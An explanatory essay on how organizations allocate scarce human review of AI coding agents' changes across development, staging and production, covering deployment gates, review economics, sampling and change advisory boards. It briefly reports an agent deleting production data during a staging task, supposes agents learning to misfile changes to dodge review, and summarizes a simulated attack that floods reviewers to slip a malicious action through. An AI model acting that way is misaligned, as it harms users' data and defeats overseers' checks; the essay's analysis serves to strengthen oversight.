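# Allocating human review of AI agents across development, staging and production

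## Environments, deployment gates and the shortage of reviewers

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model carries out a person's task by writing code, running commands and reading the results over many steps. Organizations that use agents to write and operate software now receive more proposed changes than their engineers can read, so they have to choose which ones a person will review. Most choose largely by environment, giving agents wide freedom in development, where engineers write code, less in staging, where they test it, and little in production, where customers use it.

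An environment is a separate copy of a software system, with its own data and permissions, that serves one purpose. In development, people and agents write changes. In staging, they test those changes under realistic conditions. Production is the copy that real users and data depend on. A change is a proposed alteration to code, configuration or infrastructure. GitHub calls it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. A deployment gate is a condition, checked by a person or a machine, that a change must meet before it enters the next environment.

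### One change, from sandbox to production

Suppose an engineer asks GitHub's Copilot cloud agent to fix a rounding error in a shop's invoices. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the agent can edit code and run tests in a temporary development environment, which GitHub destroys when the session ends. A firewall blocks connections to unauthorized hosts by default. The agent can access one repository (a project's store of code and its history) and can write to only one branch, a parallel line of edits that leaves the main version unchanged. It receives no secrets (passwords and keys to other systems) unless somebody has deliberately added them to its environment.

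This kind of enclosure is called a sandbox. The engineer can undo nearly everything the agent does in it by deleting it, and can stop the work at any time by abandoning the task. Both safeguards are weaker if a team gives the agent credentials for a live system, because deleting the sandbox does not undo what the agent did with them.

When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request. GitHub tests the change through workflows, which are scripts that may also hold privileges and secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that, by default, a person must inspect the agent's edits and click a button before any workflow starts. Otherwise, an agent that had altered a workflow file could run its altered version with the workflow's secrets. Teams can turn this requirement off. After the tests, a person reads the change and merges it into the main version. If the repository requires approvals,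 the approval of the engineer who requested the work does not count toward the required number, so somebody else must approve the change. The change is still easy to reverse at this point, because another change can restore the old text.

After the merge, a pipeline (an automated sequence of builds, tests and deployments) usually takes over. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a reference pipeline with two environments before production. End-to-end tests run in "beta", and all must pass before the change moves to "gamma", which hosts the application in two geographic regions. A person must then approve the deployment before the pipeline updates production in six regions, in three waves of two. Each environment has its own AWS account, which makes it harder for a mistake in gamma to reach production. Operators can rebuild a broken staging system from scratch, provided that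 nothing in it affected anything outside it. A staging leak occurs when an action in development or staging affects production.

Amazon's own teams rely on human review before the merge, whereas the other Amazon design adds an approval just before release. According to an account in InfoQ, a software trade publication, a colleague reviews every change bound for production, and the pipeline enforces that review. Under full automation, no human acts between the merge and the deployment. The remaining checks are tests in successive environments and staged rollout, which means releasing to a small share of machines or users first.

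The invoice repair first affects customers in production. The agent that wrote it normally has no access to this environment; the deployment pipeline has the credentials. On-call engineers can halt the rollout or restore the old code, perhaps within minutes, but they cannot recall invoices already sent with wrong totals.

### Actions, changes and releases

On this route, a person can review a single action, such as running a command; a change, such as the edit to the rounding code; or a release, which makes one or more changes available to users.

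Review of actions takes place while the agent works. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot runs on the engineer's own machine and asks for permission before it modifies a file or runs a command that may be dangerous. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two separate controls, sandbox mode and approval policy. Sandbox mode limits what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write and whether it can reach the network. Approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and on a local machine the agent can typically touch only the current workspace. Most commands can do little harm inside a tight sandbox, so the approval policy can let the agent run them without asking the engineer. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's aim as letting developers move quickly on low-risk actions while making higher-risk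 ones explicit.

Only reviewing an agent's actions before they run can prevent immediate damage, such as the deletion of a folder. Reviewing the finished code the next morning is too late. But a long session can produce many approval prompts, and reviewers become less attentive as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue. Engineers can also turn the prompts off. According to GitHub's card, people who run the command-line tool in autopilot mode typically grant it full permissions.

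When programmers say "code review", they ordinarily mean review of a change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure: an author submits a pull request, one or more colleagues inspect and comment on the altered lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. Teams use review to find defects, spread knowledge of the code and share responsibility for it. The reviewer sees the text that the agent produced but not necessarily the commands it ran along the way, although Copilot's commits link to a log of the session. The reviewer also does not see the condition of the production system when the change arrives.

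Someone who approves a release may never read the code. They need to know whether the tests passed, whether it is a sensible hour to deploy, and whether anyone is available to reverse the release. A release can fail even when each change in it looked sound alone. One team in the study by Newman and colleagues had several interdependent pull requests open at once, which made it impossible to know the consequences of merging any of them.

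Agents increase commits, projects and releases at different rates. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. It estimated that autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents cumulatively increased commits (saved sets of edits) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. If those averages held for a single team, it would write 2.8 times as many commits and ship 1.3 times as many releases, so each release would contain about twice as many commits as before. A reviewer who checks releases would therefore have a slightly longer queue of much larger items. According to the study, the pattern is consistent with human bottlenecks later in the process, so the modest rise in releases may partly reflect a shortage of people to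 check the work.

### How a deployment gate works on GitHub

GitHub implements the gate as protection rules that a team attaches to a named environment. Any job that refers to that environment, such as a production deployment, must satisfy the rules before it can proceed. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes what the rules can require.

A team can list up to six required reviewers, each a person or a group, but only one needs to approve. Listing more reviewers therefore makes it easier to find an approver but does not require a second review. The reviewer receives a notification, opens the run and approves or rejects it, with an optional comment. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* states that a rejection makes the workflow fail.

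In October 2023, GitHub introduced a separate setting that prevents people from approving deployments they started. Before then, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023), anyone on the list of required reviewers could approve a deployment they had triggered. The setting is optional, and it depends on who started the run, which with agents may not be the person who wanted the change. If Alice asks an agent for an edit and Bob starts the deployment by merging it, the setting prevents Bob, but not Alice, from approving the deployment.

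Wait timers delay a job by 1 to 43,200 minutes (30 days). They use no reviewer time, and they leave time for staging tests or a worried colleague to find a problem. Teams can also restrict which branches may deploy to an environment, or connect outside services that automatically approve or block a deployment, based on monitoring data, for example.

The strongest rule lets a team store production secrets in the protected environment, where GitHub withholds them from a job until a required reviewer approves it. Once approved, the job can use every secret in that environment, including those the deployment does not need. The rule protects only the copies stored there. If the same production key is also in a file on someone's laptop, an agent that finds the file can use the key without going through GitHub.

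By default, administrators can bypass the rules by selecting the waiting jobs, entering a comment and clicking a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying". A team can disable the bypass. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers and wait timers are available only for public repositories, so a small company with private code on one of those plans may have an environment called "production" with no human gate in front of it.

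### Stakes and the name of the environment

Because the review rules depend on the environment, its name determines how much review an action gets. This works only to the extent that the name reflects the stakes, meaning the loss if an action goes wrong, including how hard the damage is to undo. The stakes depend partly on the blast radius, which is the number of systems, users or records that one failure can reach. Multiplying the stakes by the probability of error gives the expected loss, which can be large even when an error is unlikely.

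Take two jobs, with invented figures. An agent corrects the wording of a help page in production. There is a 1 in 20 chance that it introduces a new mistake, which would cost $50 to put right, so the expected loss is $2.50. Another agent runs a test in staging on a copy of the customer database. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the job exposes the records, at a cost of $500,000, and the expected loss is $500. The staging job is 50 times less likely to go wrong and has 200 times the expected loss. A policy that goes by environment sends the help page to a reviewer and waves the database job through. (Not every text edit is trivial, of course. An agent that alters a price or a contract term has also edited text.)

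Some test systems hold real data that outsiders can reach, as happened at the Hungarian internet and television provider Digi. In April 2018, after a technical fault, Digi created a test database containing about a third of its customer data, according to Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 81*. The company then forgot about it. In September 2019, an ethical hacker got in through a flaw in Digi's website and reported it. The flaw had been public knowledge for nine years and the data lacked adequate encryption, according to the lawyer Bálint Halász in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints (about €260,000) and later reduced the fine to 80 million.

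In this case, which involved no AI agent, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may copy customer data into a test database if the testing is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, but may not keep the copy for longer than the tests require. A test system can therefore lawfully hold real customer data, so a team cannot assume that an agent's work is harmless because the environment is called "test" or "staging". The team can try to make these labels reliable by keeping real data and live credentials out of staging, or it can rate the stakes of each job separately, which takes more work.

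### Too few reviewers

Some of the evidence that human review has become scarce comes from companies that sell review tools. CodeRabbit, a vendor of AI code review, sponsored the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reported the results in November 2026. In the survey, 45% named the capacity to review code as the single biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown in size.

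In the same survey, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, so many organizations must do both. The quality of the manual review is more doubtful, because 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

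CodeRabbit gains if buyers believe in a shortage, and all of these figures are respondents' own impressions. A useful check is the study by Newman and colleagues, who interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said that keeping up with review had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. More respondents reported an increase than a decrease in oversized changes (60% against 13%) and in reviews less thorough than they had wanted (47% against 19%). The response rate was only 9%, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to answer. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI review through GitHub, but one of their main results would not help to sell it. Developers who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty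 keeping up than those who did not, probably because heavy workloads drive people to the tools. Most respondents still thought that AI had made their reviews better and faster.

The median developer in that survey spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. A review budget is the reviewer time available over a given period, treated as fixed. If the number of pull requests rises by 25% and the hours stay the same, each one gets a fifth less time, without accounting for their greater size. One interviewee said that colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

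Reviewers used to divide their limited time according to who wrote a change, reading a newcomer's work closely and skimming that of a colleague with a good record. Several told Newman and colleagues that this no longer works when they cannot tell how much of a change its nominal author wrote or even read. One now feels obliged to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's blast radius.

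## How to divide a fixed number of review hours

Reviewers who cannot read everything need a way to rank what is waiting. Suppose a change has probability p of being harmful and would cost L if the harm took effect, so its expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who spends t minutes on it has a chance d of catching the harm, and so avoids p × L × d on average. The value of each minute is therefore

p × L × d / t.

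A team with a fixed number of minutes avoids the most loss by reviewing changes in order of value per minute, highest first, until time runs out. A risk rating alone is a poor guide because a change that is probably wrong may do little harm, take an hour to read, or contain a kind of error that reviewers rarely notice. If reviewers almost never notice the error (d is close to zero), reading even a potentially disastrous change achieves almost nothing, and the team needs another safeguard, such as an automated test or a staged rollout.

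*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers written by language models in nearly the same way. It calculates the value of reviewing each answer by multiplying the risk of error by its impact and by how readily somebody could correct it, then dividing by the cost of review. The researchers tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by value selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but the source data supplied a direct correction for about 43 of those chosen by risk and about 102 of those chosen by value. The test was a simulation with no human reviewers, and the researchers planted the errors and decided which ones counted as correctable.

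The value ranking also left more of the severe errors unread, because they were harder to correct. In code review, a reviewer can block a harmful change without knowing how to fix it, so d should measure the chance of noticing the harm rather than of fixing it.

Sorting reviews by value per minute can lead to a slightly worse choice at the end of the day. With 40 minutes left, a 30-minute review worth $60 ranks above a 40-minute review worth $70, but choosing it leaves ten minutes unused and avoids $10 less in losses. Finding the best set of reviews for the available time is known as a knapsack problem. The difference is small for a team with many short reviews.

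### Three environments and 1,800 minutes

A hypothetical company has 1,800 reviewer minutes (30 hours) a day. That is the combined review time of 15 to 25 developers, based on the median of 6 to 10 hours a week in the survey by Newman and colleagues. The company's agents propose 1,250 changes a day, each of which takes effect in development, staging or production. In each environment, reviewers catch half of the harmful changes they read (d = 0.5).

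| Environment | Changes a day | p | L | Minutes per review | Minutes to review all | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 1,000 | 5% | $50 | 5 | 5,000 | $0.25 |
| Staging | 200 | 3% | $500 | 10 | 2,000 | $0.75 |
| Production | 50 | 2% | $50,000 | 30 | 1,500 | $16.67 |

Reviewing everything would take 8,500 minutes. Working in priority order, the team first reads all 50 production changes, which takes 1,500 minutes and avoids $25,000 of expected loss. It spends the remaining 300 minutes on 30 staging changes, leaving no time for development changes. The staging reviews avoid another $225, for a total of $25,225.

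If the team instead reviewed an equal share of each class, it could read about 21% of each. It would spend more than half of its time on development and reach only 10 or 11 of the 50 production changes. That plan avoids about $5,876, less than a quarter as much for the same hours.

Reviewing in priority order still leaves an expected loss of $30,275 a day. About $25,000 of this comes from production changes that a reviewer read and passed, because d is only 0.5. A team that already reviews in priority order therefore gains far more from better production review, or from a rollout that limits the damage, than from extending review to the other environments.

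### When a second reading beats a first

The plan above allows one reading per change, but the 300 leftover minutes would be better used for second readings of production changes. After one reading, a production change still has a 1% chance of being harmful. If a second reviewer catches half of what the first one missed, a 30-minute second reading avoids $250 in expected losses, or $8.33 a minute. Ten second readings would avoid $2,500, compared with $225 for the 30 staging reviews.

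A second reading may catch less than half of the remaining harm, since the second reviewer may have the same blind spots as the first. But it has to catch only 4.5% to match a first reading in staging. If every reading did halve the remaining risk, the fifth would still be worth $1.04 a minute and the sixth $0.52, so the team should read each production change five times before it reads one from staging. In general, when returns diminish, the team should keep moving minutes between classes until the last minute spent on each one avoids the same loss.

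*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives a continuous version of this rule from a model of a review queue in which each extra minute of review removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. A reviewer should skip any draft whose probability of error is below the cost of reviewer time divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the loss from an error. Above that threshold, review time should grow with the logarithm of the risk.

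In the model, reviewing one draft delays everything else in the queue, so when the queue is long, a draft needs a higher chance of error to be worth reviewing. In one numerical run, this threshold rose from 10.6% to 32.9% as risky drafts became more common, so rational reviewers skipped more drafts just as the drafts became more dangerous. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it suggests that a team should reserve time for production changes in advance instead of leaving each reviewer to balance scrutiny against the queue.

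Some reviews are not worth doing even when there is time for them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends review only if the probability of error exceeds the probability that remains after review plus the ratio of the review's cost to the loss. Suppose the invented company pays its reviewers $90 an hour. A staging review then costs $15, which is 3% of the $500 loss. Adding the 1.5% chance of harm that remains after review gives a threshold of 4.5%, but a staging change has only a 3% chance of being harmful. The 30 staging reviews would cost $450 in wages and avoid an expected $225 of loss. In production the threshold is about 1.1%, well below the 2% chance of harm, so review is worth its cost.

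### Staging changes that reach production

So far we have assumed that a harmful staging change damages only staging. Let q be the probability that it damages production instead, as happened at PocketOS, a software company where an agent working on a staging task deleted production data. The expected loss from a harmful staging change is then (1 − q) × $500 + q × $50,000.

At q = 5%, this comes to $2,975, almost six times the original figure. The expected loss from the 170 unreviewed staging changes in the priority plan rises from $2,550 a day to about $15,170. A minute of staging review is now worth $4.46, still less than a minute spent on a first reading in production but more than a minute spent on a third. When q is above about 21%, reviewing staging changes is worth more per minute than reviewing production changes, and the team should review them first.

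A team can respond by reviewing more staging changes or by making it harder for those changes to reach production. Reviewing all 170 would take 1,700 minutes, nearly the entire daily budget, and would avoid only about $7,590 because reviewers miss half of the harm. Separating the environments can replace this review. If the team removed every production credential and connection from staging, and q fell to zero, it would avoid about $12,620 a day and use no reviewer time once the work was done.

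Nobody can observe q directly, so the ranking depends on how well the team knows what its staging systems can reach. A team that believes it has separated its environments will set q to zero and rank staging low, but one forgotten key can make that estimate wrong for every agent able to find it.

### Why the lowest tier needs random samples

A risk tier is a class of changes that all receive the same level of review. Under the priority plan, the development tier receives no review. The estimate that 5% of its changes are harmful may have been right at first, but if the rate rose to 15%, the reviewers' work would not reveal the increase.

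A team can use random samples to put an upper limit on the rate of harmful changes. If a proportion p of changes is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen changes are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n reviews with no failures, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. With 30 clean reviews, it can say only that the rate is below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean reviews, or 250 hours at five minutes each.

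Even this bound is too optimistic if reviewers miss harmful changes. When d is 0.5, they miss half of the harmful changes in the sample, and the team needs about 6,000 clean reviews for the same assurance. The bound also assumes that failures are independent. If one model wrote all the changes from the same faulty instructions, the team may learn little more from reviewing a hundred of them than from reviewing ten.

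Detecting a serious problem takes far fewer reviews than proving a very low rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI researchers about work done largely by AI, to find out whether anyone understands it. By the paper's calculations, if a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. Auditors may skip a project that looks low-risk, unless it was picked at random. If they could skip random picks too, the sample would come to reflect their own beliefs about where problems lie.

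At the invented company, 90 minutes a day would be enough for 18 random development reviews. Taking that time from nine staging reviews would increase the expected loss by about $45 a day, a small cost for the only information the team has about four-fifths of its changes. But 3,000 reviews would take 167 days at that pace, and by then the agents and the code would probably have changed.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) models this ageing of evidence for payment fraud, where staff audit a sample of the cases a machine has approved. The calculation allows for how much the risk may have changed since each audit. With an allowance of 2.5% per period, the share of cases that the evidence justified automating fell to 5.4% in two historical data sets and 59.5% in a third. With an allowance of 10%, the share fell to zero in all three. Low tiers therefore need continuous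 sampling, and a long clean record from last year's agent is weak evidence about this year's agent.

A clean record in one tier is also weak evidence about another. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and not counting evidence from one class towards another. Under this rule, three thousand good edits to documentation would not count towards letting the agent alter a database.

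### Reviewers who tire

The worked example holds d at 0.5 however much the reviewers read. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In this model, a program scores each action an agent proposes and escalates the riskier ones to a person. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests. After that, each request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

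Turan ran the model on 125 labelled agent actions. With a reviewer who stayed fresh for 25 requests, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best escalation rate was 64%, which let 42% through. The best rate was also 64% for a reviewer who stayed fresh for 10 requests, and 72% for one who stayed fresh for 50. Escalating more than that made the system less safe, because requests about less risky actions wore out the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrived.

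As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. No human reviewers took part. The best escalation rates also depend on the data. Turan chose hard cases, and the paper labels 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous. The rates are therefore not evidence that a team whose agents rarely propose anything dangerous should escalate two-thirds of their actions.

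The invented company's 30 staging reviews avoid $225 a day in losses. If they tired the reviewers enough to lower d in production from 50% to 49.5%, the company would lose $250 a day there and be worse off overall. A low-value review therefore has to be worth the reviewers' attention as well as their time, and a team that cannot avoid such reviews should at least do its production reviews first, while people are fresh.

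An organization can protect that attention by capping the load. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for Australia's industry department, recommends a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, in each risk tier and period. The organization would track signs of strain, such as the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each item. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. This keeps the number of changes within what reviewers can read, whereas in the worked example more changes mean that more go unread.

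No experiment backs this guidance, and each organization has to find its own limit. The report suggests doing this by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This test also measures d.

### Rules that learn where review helps

The priority rule assumes that the team already knows p. Two other proposals from 2026 are for cases where an agent's reliability varies by task and the team has to learn it during the work.

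Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, seeks the least oversight that still meets a quality target. The answer resembles water-filling, a method from communications engineering that spreads limited transmission power over several channels according to how much each can benefit. Here, the quantity to spread is the amount of work an agent does under supervision. If an agent gets a proportion s of a kind of task right, the formula gives that kind a weight of s × √(s(1 − s)), up to a ceiling. The weight is highest when s is 75%. Review adds little when the agent is nearly always right, and most of the output needs redoing anyway when the agent is usually wrong.

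This weight does not depend on how much harm an error causes. In the invented company, agents are right 95% of the time in development, 97% in staging and 98% in production. The formula would therefore place the most supervised work in development and the least in production, even if a production failure cost a billion dollars. It may help a team choose which of several tasks with similar stakes to give an agent, but it cannot divide review hours between environments.

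A second result in Azevedo's paper is more useful for that purpose. The minimum share of work that people must review is the gap between the target success rate and the agent's own, divided by the product of the agent's error rate and the share of errors that review catches. If an agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the target is 80%, the minimum share is 85%. In the invented company's production environment, a target of 99% would require review of every change. A single reading at d = 0.5 cannot achieve a higher target, so the company would need better agents, better reviewers or another kind of check.

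Azevedo also warns of "masking", in which good review hides a weak agent. If an agent is right 67% of the time and reviewers correct 70% of its errors, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work may then give the agent more freedom. Teams should therefore estimate p from agents' work before reviewers correct it. Support for this theory comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow. The simulated agents do not change their behaviour in response to review.

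*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a firm that uses AI to predict the answers to many survey questions and pays for some human answers to correct the predictions. Each additional human answer to a question helps less than the one before, so the best number of human answers for each question is proportional to the square root of (importance × difficulty / cost). Difficulty is the variation in human answers that the AI fails to predict. All else equal, a question four times as difficult gets twice as many human answers.

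The firm does not know the questions' difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them as it spends. At each step it buys an answer to the question with the highest optimistic estimate of gain per dollar. When a question has few answers, its difficulty is uncertain and its optimistic estimate is high, which keeps the method from abandoning it because of a few lucky early results.

In synthetic data, the method matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. When the researchers repeatedly drew samples from a real survey of 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. The advantage was larger where the questions differed more in difficulty.

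That study's goal is to estimate an average accurately, not to find individual bad items, so the saving does not carry over to reviewing changes before release. The method fits the random samples better. A team with several low tiers could spend more of its sampling time on those whose failure rates are both important and uncertain.

### Wrong estimates, rare disasters and authors who adapt

The most obvious objection to the rule is that p and L are guesses, and people often disagree when they rate the same action. In Turan's paper, three language models rated the 125 actions after being prompted to act as cautious, pragmatic and compliance-minded reviewers. The pragmatic one rated 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Human raters might disagree more or less than the models did.

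But a ranking based on bad guesses can still be right when the differences are large. In the invented company, a minute of review in production is worth 22 times as much as a minute in staging, so the company could have overstated the loss from a production failure twentyfold and still be right to review production first. Staging and development differ only by a factor of three, so an error could easily reverse their order. But if the estimates are roughly right, spending the 300 spare minutes on the wrong one would cost at most a few hundred dollars a day.

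Averages are more misleading when one label covers very different jobs. If reviewers catch half of the problems, a ten-minute check of the earlier staging test on customer data is worth $25 a minute, more than a check of the average production change, and a five-minute check of the help page is worth $0.25. A team can get much of the benefit of the rule by moving a few such jobs into the right tier, without precise estimates. Other teams score each change separately, as Meta does with the Diff Risk Score described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026).

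Rare losses are harder to estimate. Suppose that 99 out of 100 harmful production changes cost $1,000 and the other one costs $4.9 million. The average is still about $50,000. With 50 changes a day and a 2% chance that each is harmful, the company would have about one harmful change a day without review, and a 55% chance of going 60 days without a $4.9 million loss. If that happened, the company would estimate L at $1,000 from its records. A production review would then appear to be worth $0.33 a minute, less than a staging review, and the company would move its reviewers away from production.

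Recent losses are thus a poor basis for L where a disaster is possible. A team can instead estimate the cost of the worst credible failure and how much of the damage would be irreversible. Even a correct average may understate the case for review, because a company that cannot survive a loss of $4.9 million should pay more than the expected loss to avoid it. Reid and colleagues recommend that machines handle low-risk, reversible actions while people continue to review irreversible or high-impact ones. This amounts to a fixed requirement that applies before the ranking, with the advantage that it doesn't depend on an estimate of p.

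Finally, the developers and agents who submit changes may learn how the tiers work. A developer in a hurry can split a large change into several that each look harmless, or classify a job as staging when it touches live data. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Turan simulates a hostile version, in which an attacker hides one malicious action among routine ones to exhaust the reviewer. When the program escalated 88% of the routine actions, sending 50 of them got the malicious action approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack still worked, but only after the attacker had sent about 100.

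It helps if a program assigns the tier from the files, data and credentials that a change touches, so that the author can't choose it. Random sampling is a second defence. If reviewers sample 18 of every 1,000 development changes, an author who misfiles one change will almost certainly escape detection, but one who misfiles 50 has about a 60% chance of having at least one reviewed.

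## Change advisory boards: what surveys and a million changes show

Long before agents wrote code, large organizations had more production changes than their most experienced staff could examine. Many set up a change advisory board (CAB), a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change. The team submits a written request describing the change, its risks and a plan for reversing it, and the board decides at its next meeting whether the change may enter production.

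Manual approval is still common. LaunchDarkly's *Release Assurance* reports an undated survey in which 12% of respondents said that every production change needs manual approval, 37% that most do, 40% that only some high-risk ones do, and 10% that none do. LaunchDarkly sells software for controlling releases, and its question did not separate approval by a board from approval by a colleague.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

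The usual rules for which changes a board reviews come from ITIL, a framework for managing IT services that sorts changes into three classes. A standard change is a low-risk, repeatable task, such as renewing a security certificate. The board approves the procedure once, and staff can then follow it without asking again. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval, from a manager or the full board depending on the risk. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, cannot wait for the next meeting, so a smaller group approves it quickly and staff finish the paperwork afterwards.

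These classes are risk tiers, and they reserve the board's time for changes that are neither routine nor urgent. Approval can still be quick. Continuous Delivery (2010), a website about releasing software frequently, points out that many of a team's changes can be pre-approved as standard and that board members can authorize others in seconds. Board members can also join the team's planning meetings, so they have asked their questions before a release is ready. Other organizations use their own scales. GitLab's *Change Management* has four levels of criticality, C1 to C4, each with its own request form, and tells staff who are unsure to err on the side of caution.

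A slow board gives people a reason to misclassify changes. AXELOS's *Is it time to change change management*, published by the company that then owned ITIL, warns that emergency changes may suddenly increase as "smart people work around the approvals". It adds that requests may go to senior people with less time and knowledge, who approve them without understanding them. A board that looks only at its own queue would miss a rise in emergency changes, so it should also track their share of all changes.

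Regulated organizations often also have to follow segregation of duties, a rule that somebody other than the author must approve each change. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) lists the payment card industry's security standard and the risk framework that US federal agencies use as examples of where the rule appears. (DORA, or DevOps Research and Assessment, is a research programme, now at Google, that surveys people who build and run software.) The rule is meant to stop any individual from controlling a process from end to end, so it guards against fraud as well as mistakes.

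A board satisfies this rule, and so does a colleague who reviews the code, if the system records who wrote and who approved each change. DORA suggests adding automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. The rule is harder to satisfy when no second person reviews the change, and Meta excludes financially regulated code from automatic approval.

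### Four approval rules compared

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA's surveys of 2014 to 2017. Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) used them in *Accelerate* to look for practices associated with fast and reliable software delivery. They collected more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations, from start-ups with fewer than five employees to companies with more than 10,000. They recruited people through their mailing lists and social media advertising, and asked them to invite colleagues, a method called snowball sampling. This probably reached more people interested in modern delivery methods than a random sample would have.

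Respondents estimated how long finished code takes to reach production, how often they deploy, and how long they take to restore service after an incident. They also estimated their change failure rate, the share of production changes that cause an incident or need a fix or reversal. A clustering algorithm then grouped respondents with similar answers into low, medium and high performers. In 2017, high performers deployed 46 times as often as low performers, and their changes were a fifth as likely to fail.

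The researchers compared four approval rules:

- An outside manager or board approves every production change.
- An outside manager or board approves only high-risk changes.
- Colleagues review one another's changes.
- Nobody has to approve changes.

Teams that used peer review or had no approval process performed better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. Teams that needed outside approval performed worse. They took longer to deliver changes, deployed less often and recovered more slowly, but their change failure rate was no different. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

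That conclusion depends heavily on the definition of performance. Three of the four measures concern speed, and a board that takes a week to approve a change adds a week to its delivery time whether or not it prevents any failures. The fourth, the change failure rate, is the one that matters for safety, and it showed no link with outside approval. On that measure alone, outside approval looks neither better nor worse than having no approval process.

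The survey was also a crude way to judge the approval of high-risk changes. Suppose that 2% of a team's changes are high-risk and that a fifth of those fail. A board that prevented half of these failures would lower the team's overall failure rate by 0.2 percentage points. *Accelerate* reports failure rates in bands such as 0–15% and 16–30%, so that improvement would be invisible. A misspelt label and a day-long outage also count equally towards the rate. A board could therefore prevent one ruinous failure a year, which might be enough to justify having it, without noticeably changing the rate.

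The book's first chapter, however, lists having a board among the factors that did not predict performance. This is compatible with the book's other finding if the harm comes from requiring a board to approve every change, not from having a board. A board that coordinates teams or reviews a few unusual changes need not delay other changes.

DORA returned to the question in 2019 with separate measures of how heavy and how clear an approval process was. Respondents whose organizations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. Those who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failures. (One sentence in the report describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would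 mean fewer failures if taken literally, but the next paragraph contradicts that reading.)

These findings are all correlations between survey answers, and the cause could run the other way. DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after stability problems in production, so the teams with the worst failures may be the most likely to get a board. If boards then brought those teams' failure rates down to average, the survey would show no link between boards and failure rates, even though the boards had helped. Relying on respondents' own estimates also adds uncertainty. Toby Weston of Deutsche Bank, which ran DORA's survey internally, notes in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* that experienced teams might rate themselves more harshly than novices do.

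### How waiting enlarges a release

According to DORA, the harm arises because approvals slow delivery, so teams save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to fail. The 2019 data supported this hypothesis. The delay can be considerable even for a tiny change. Team Topologies reports that an engineer at Morgan Stanley listed everything needed to put a single line of code into production and counted 81 steps just to create the paperwork and get it approved.

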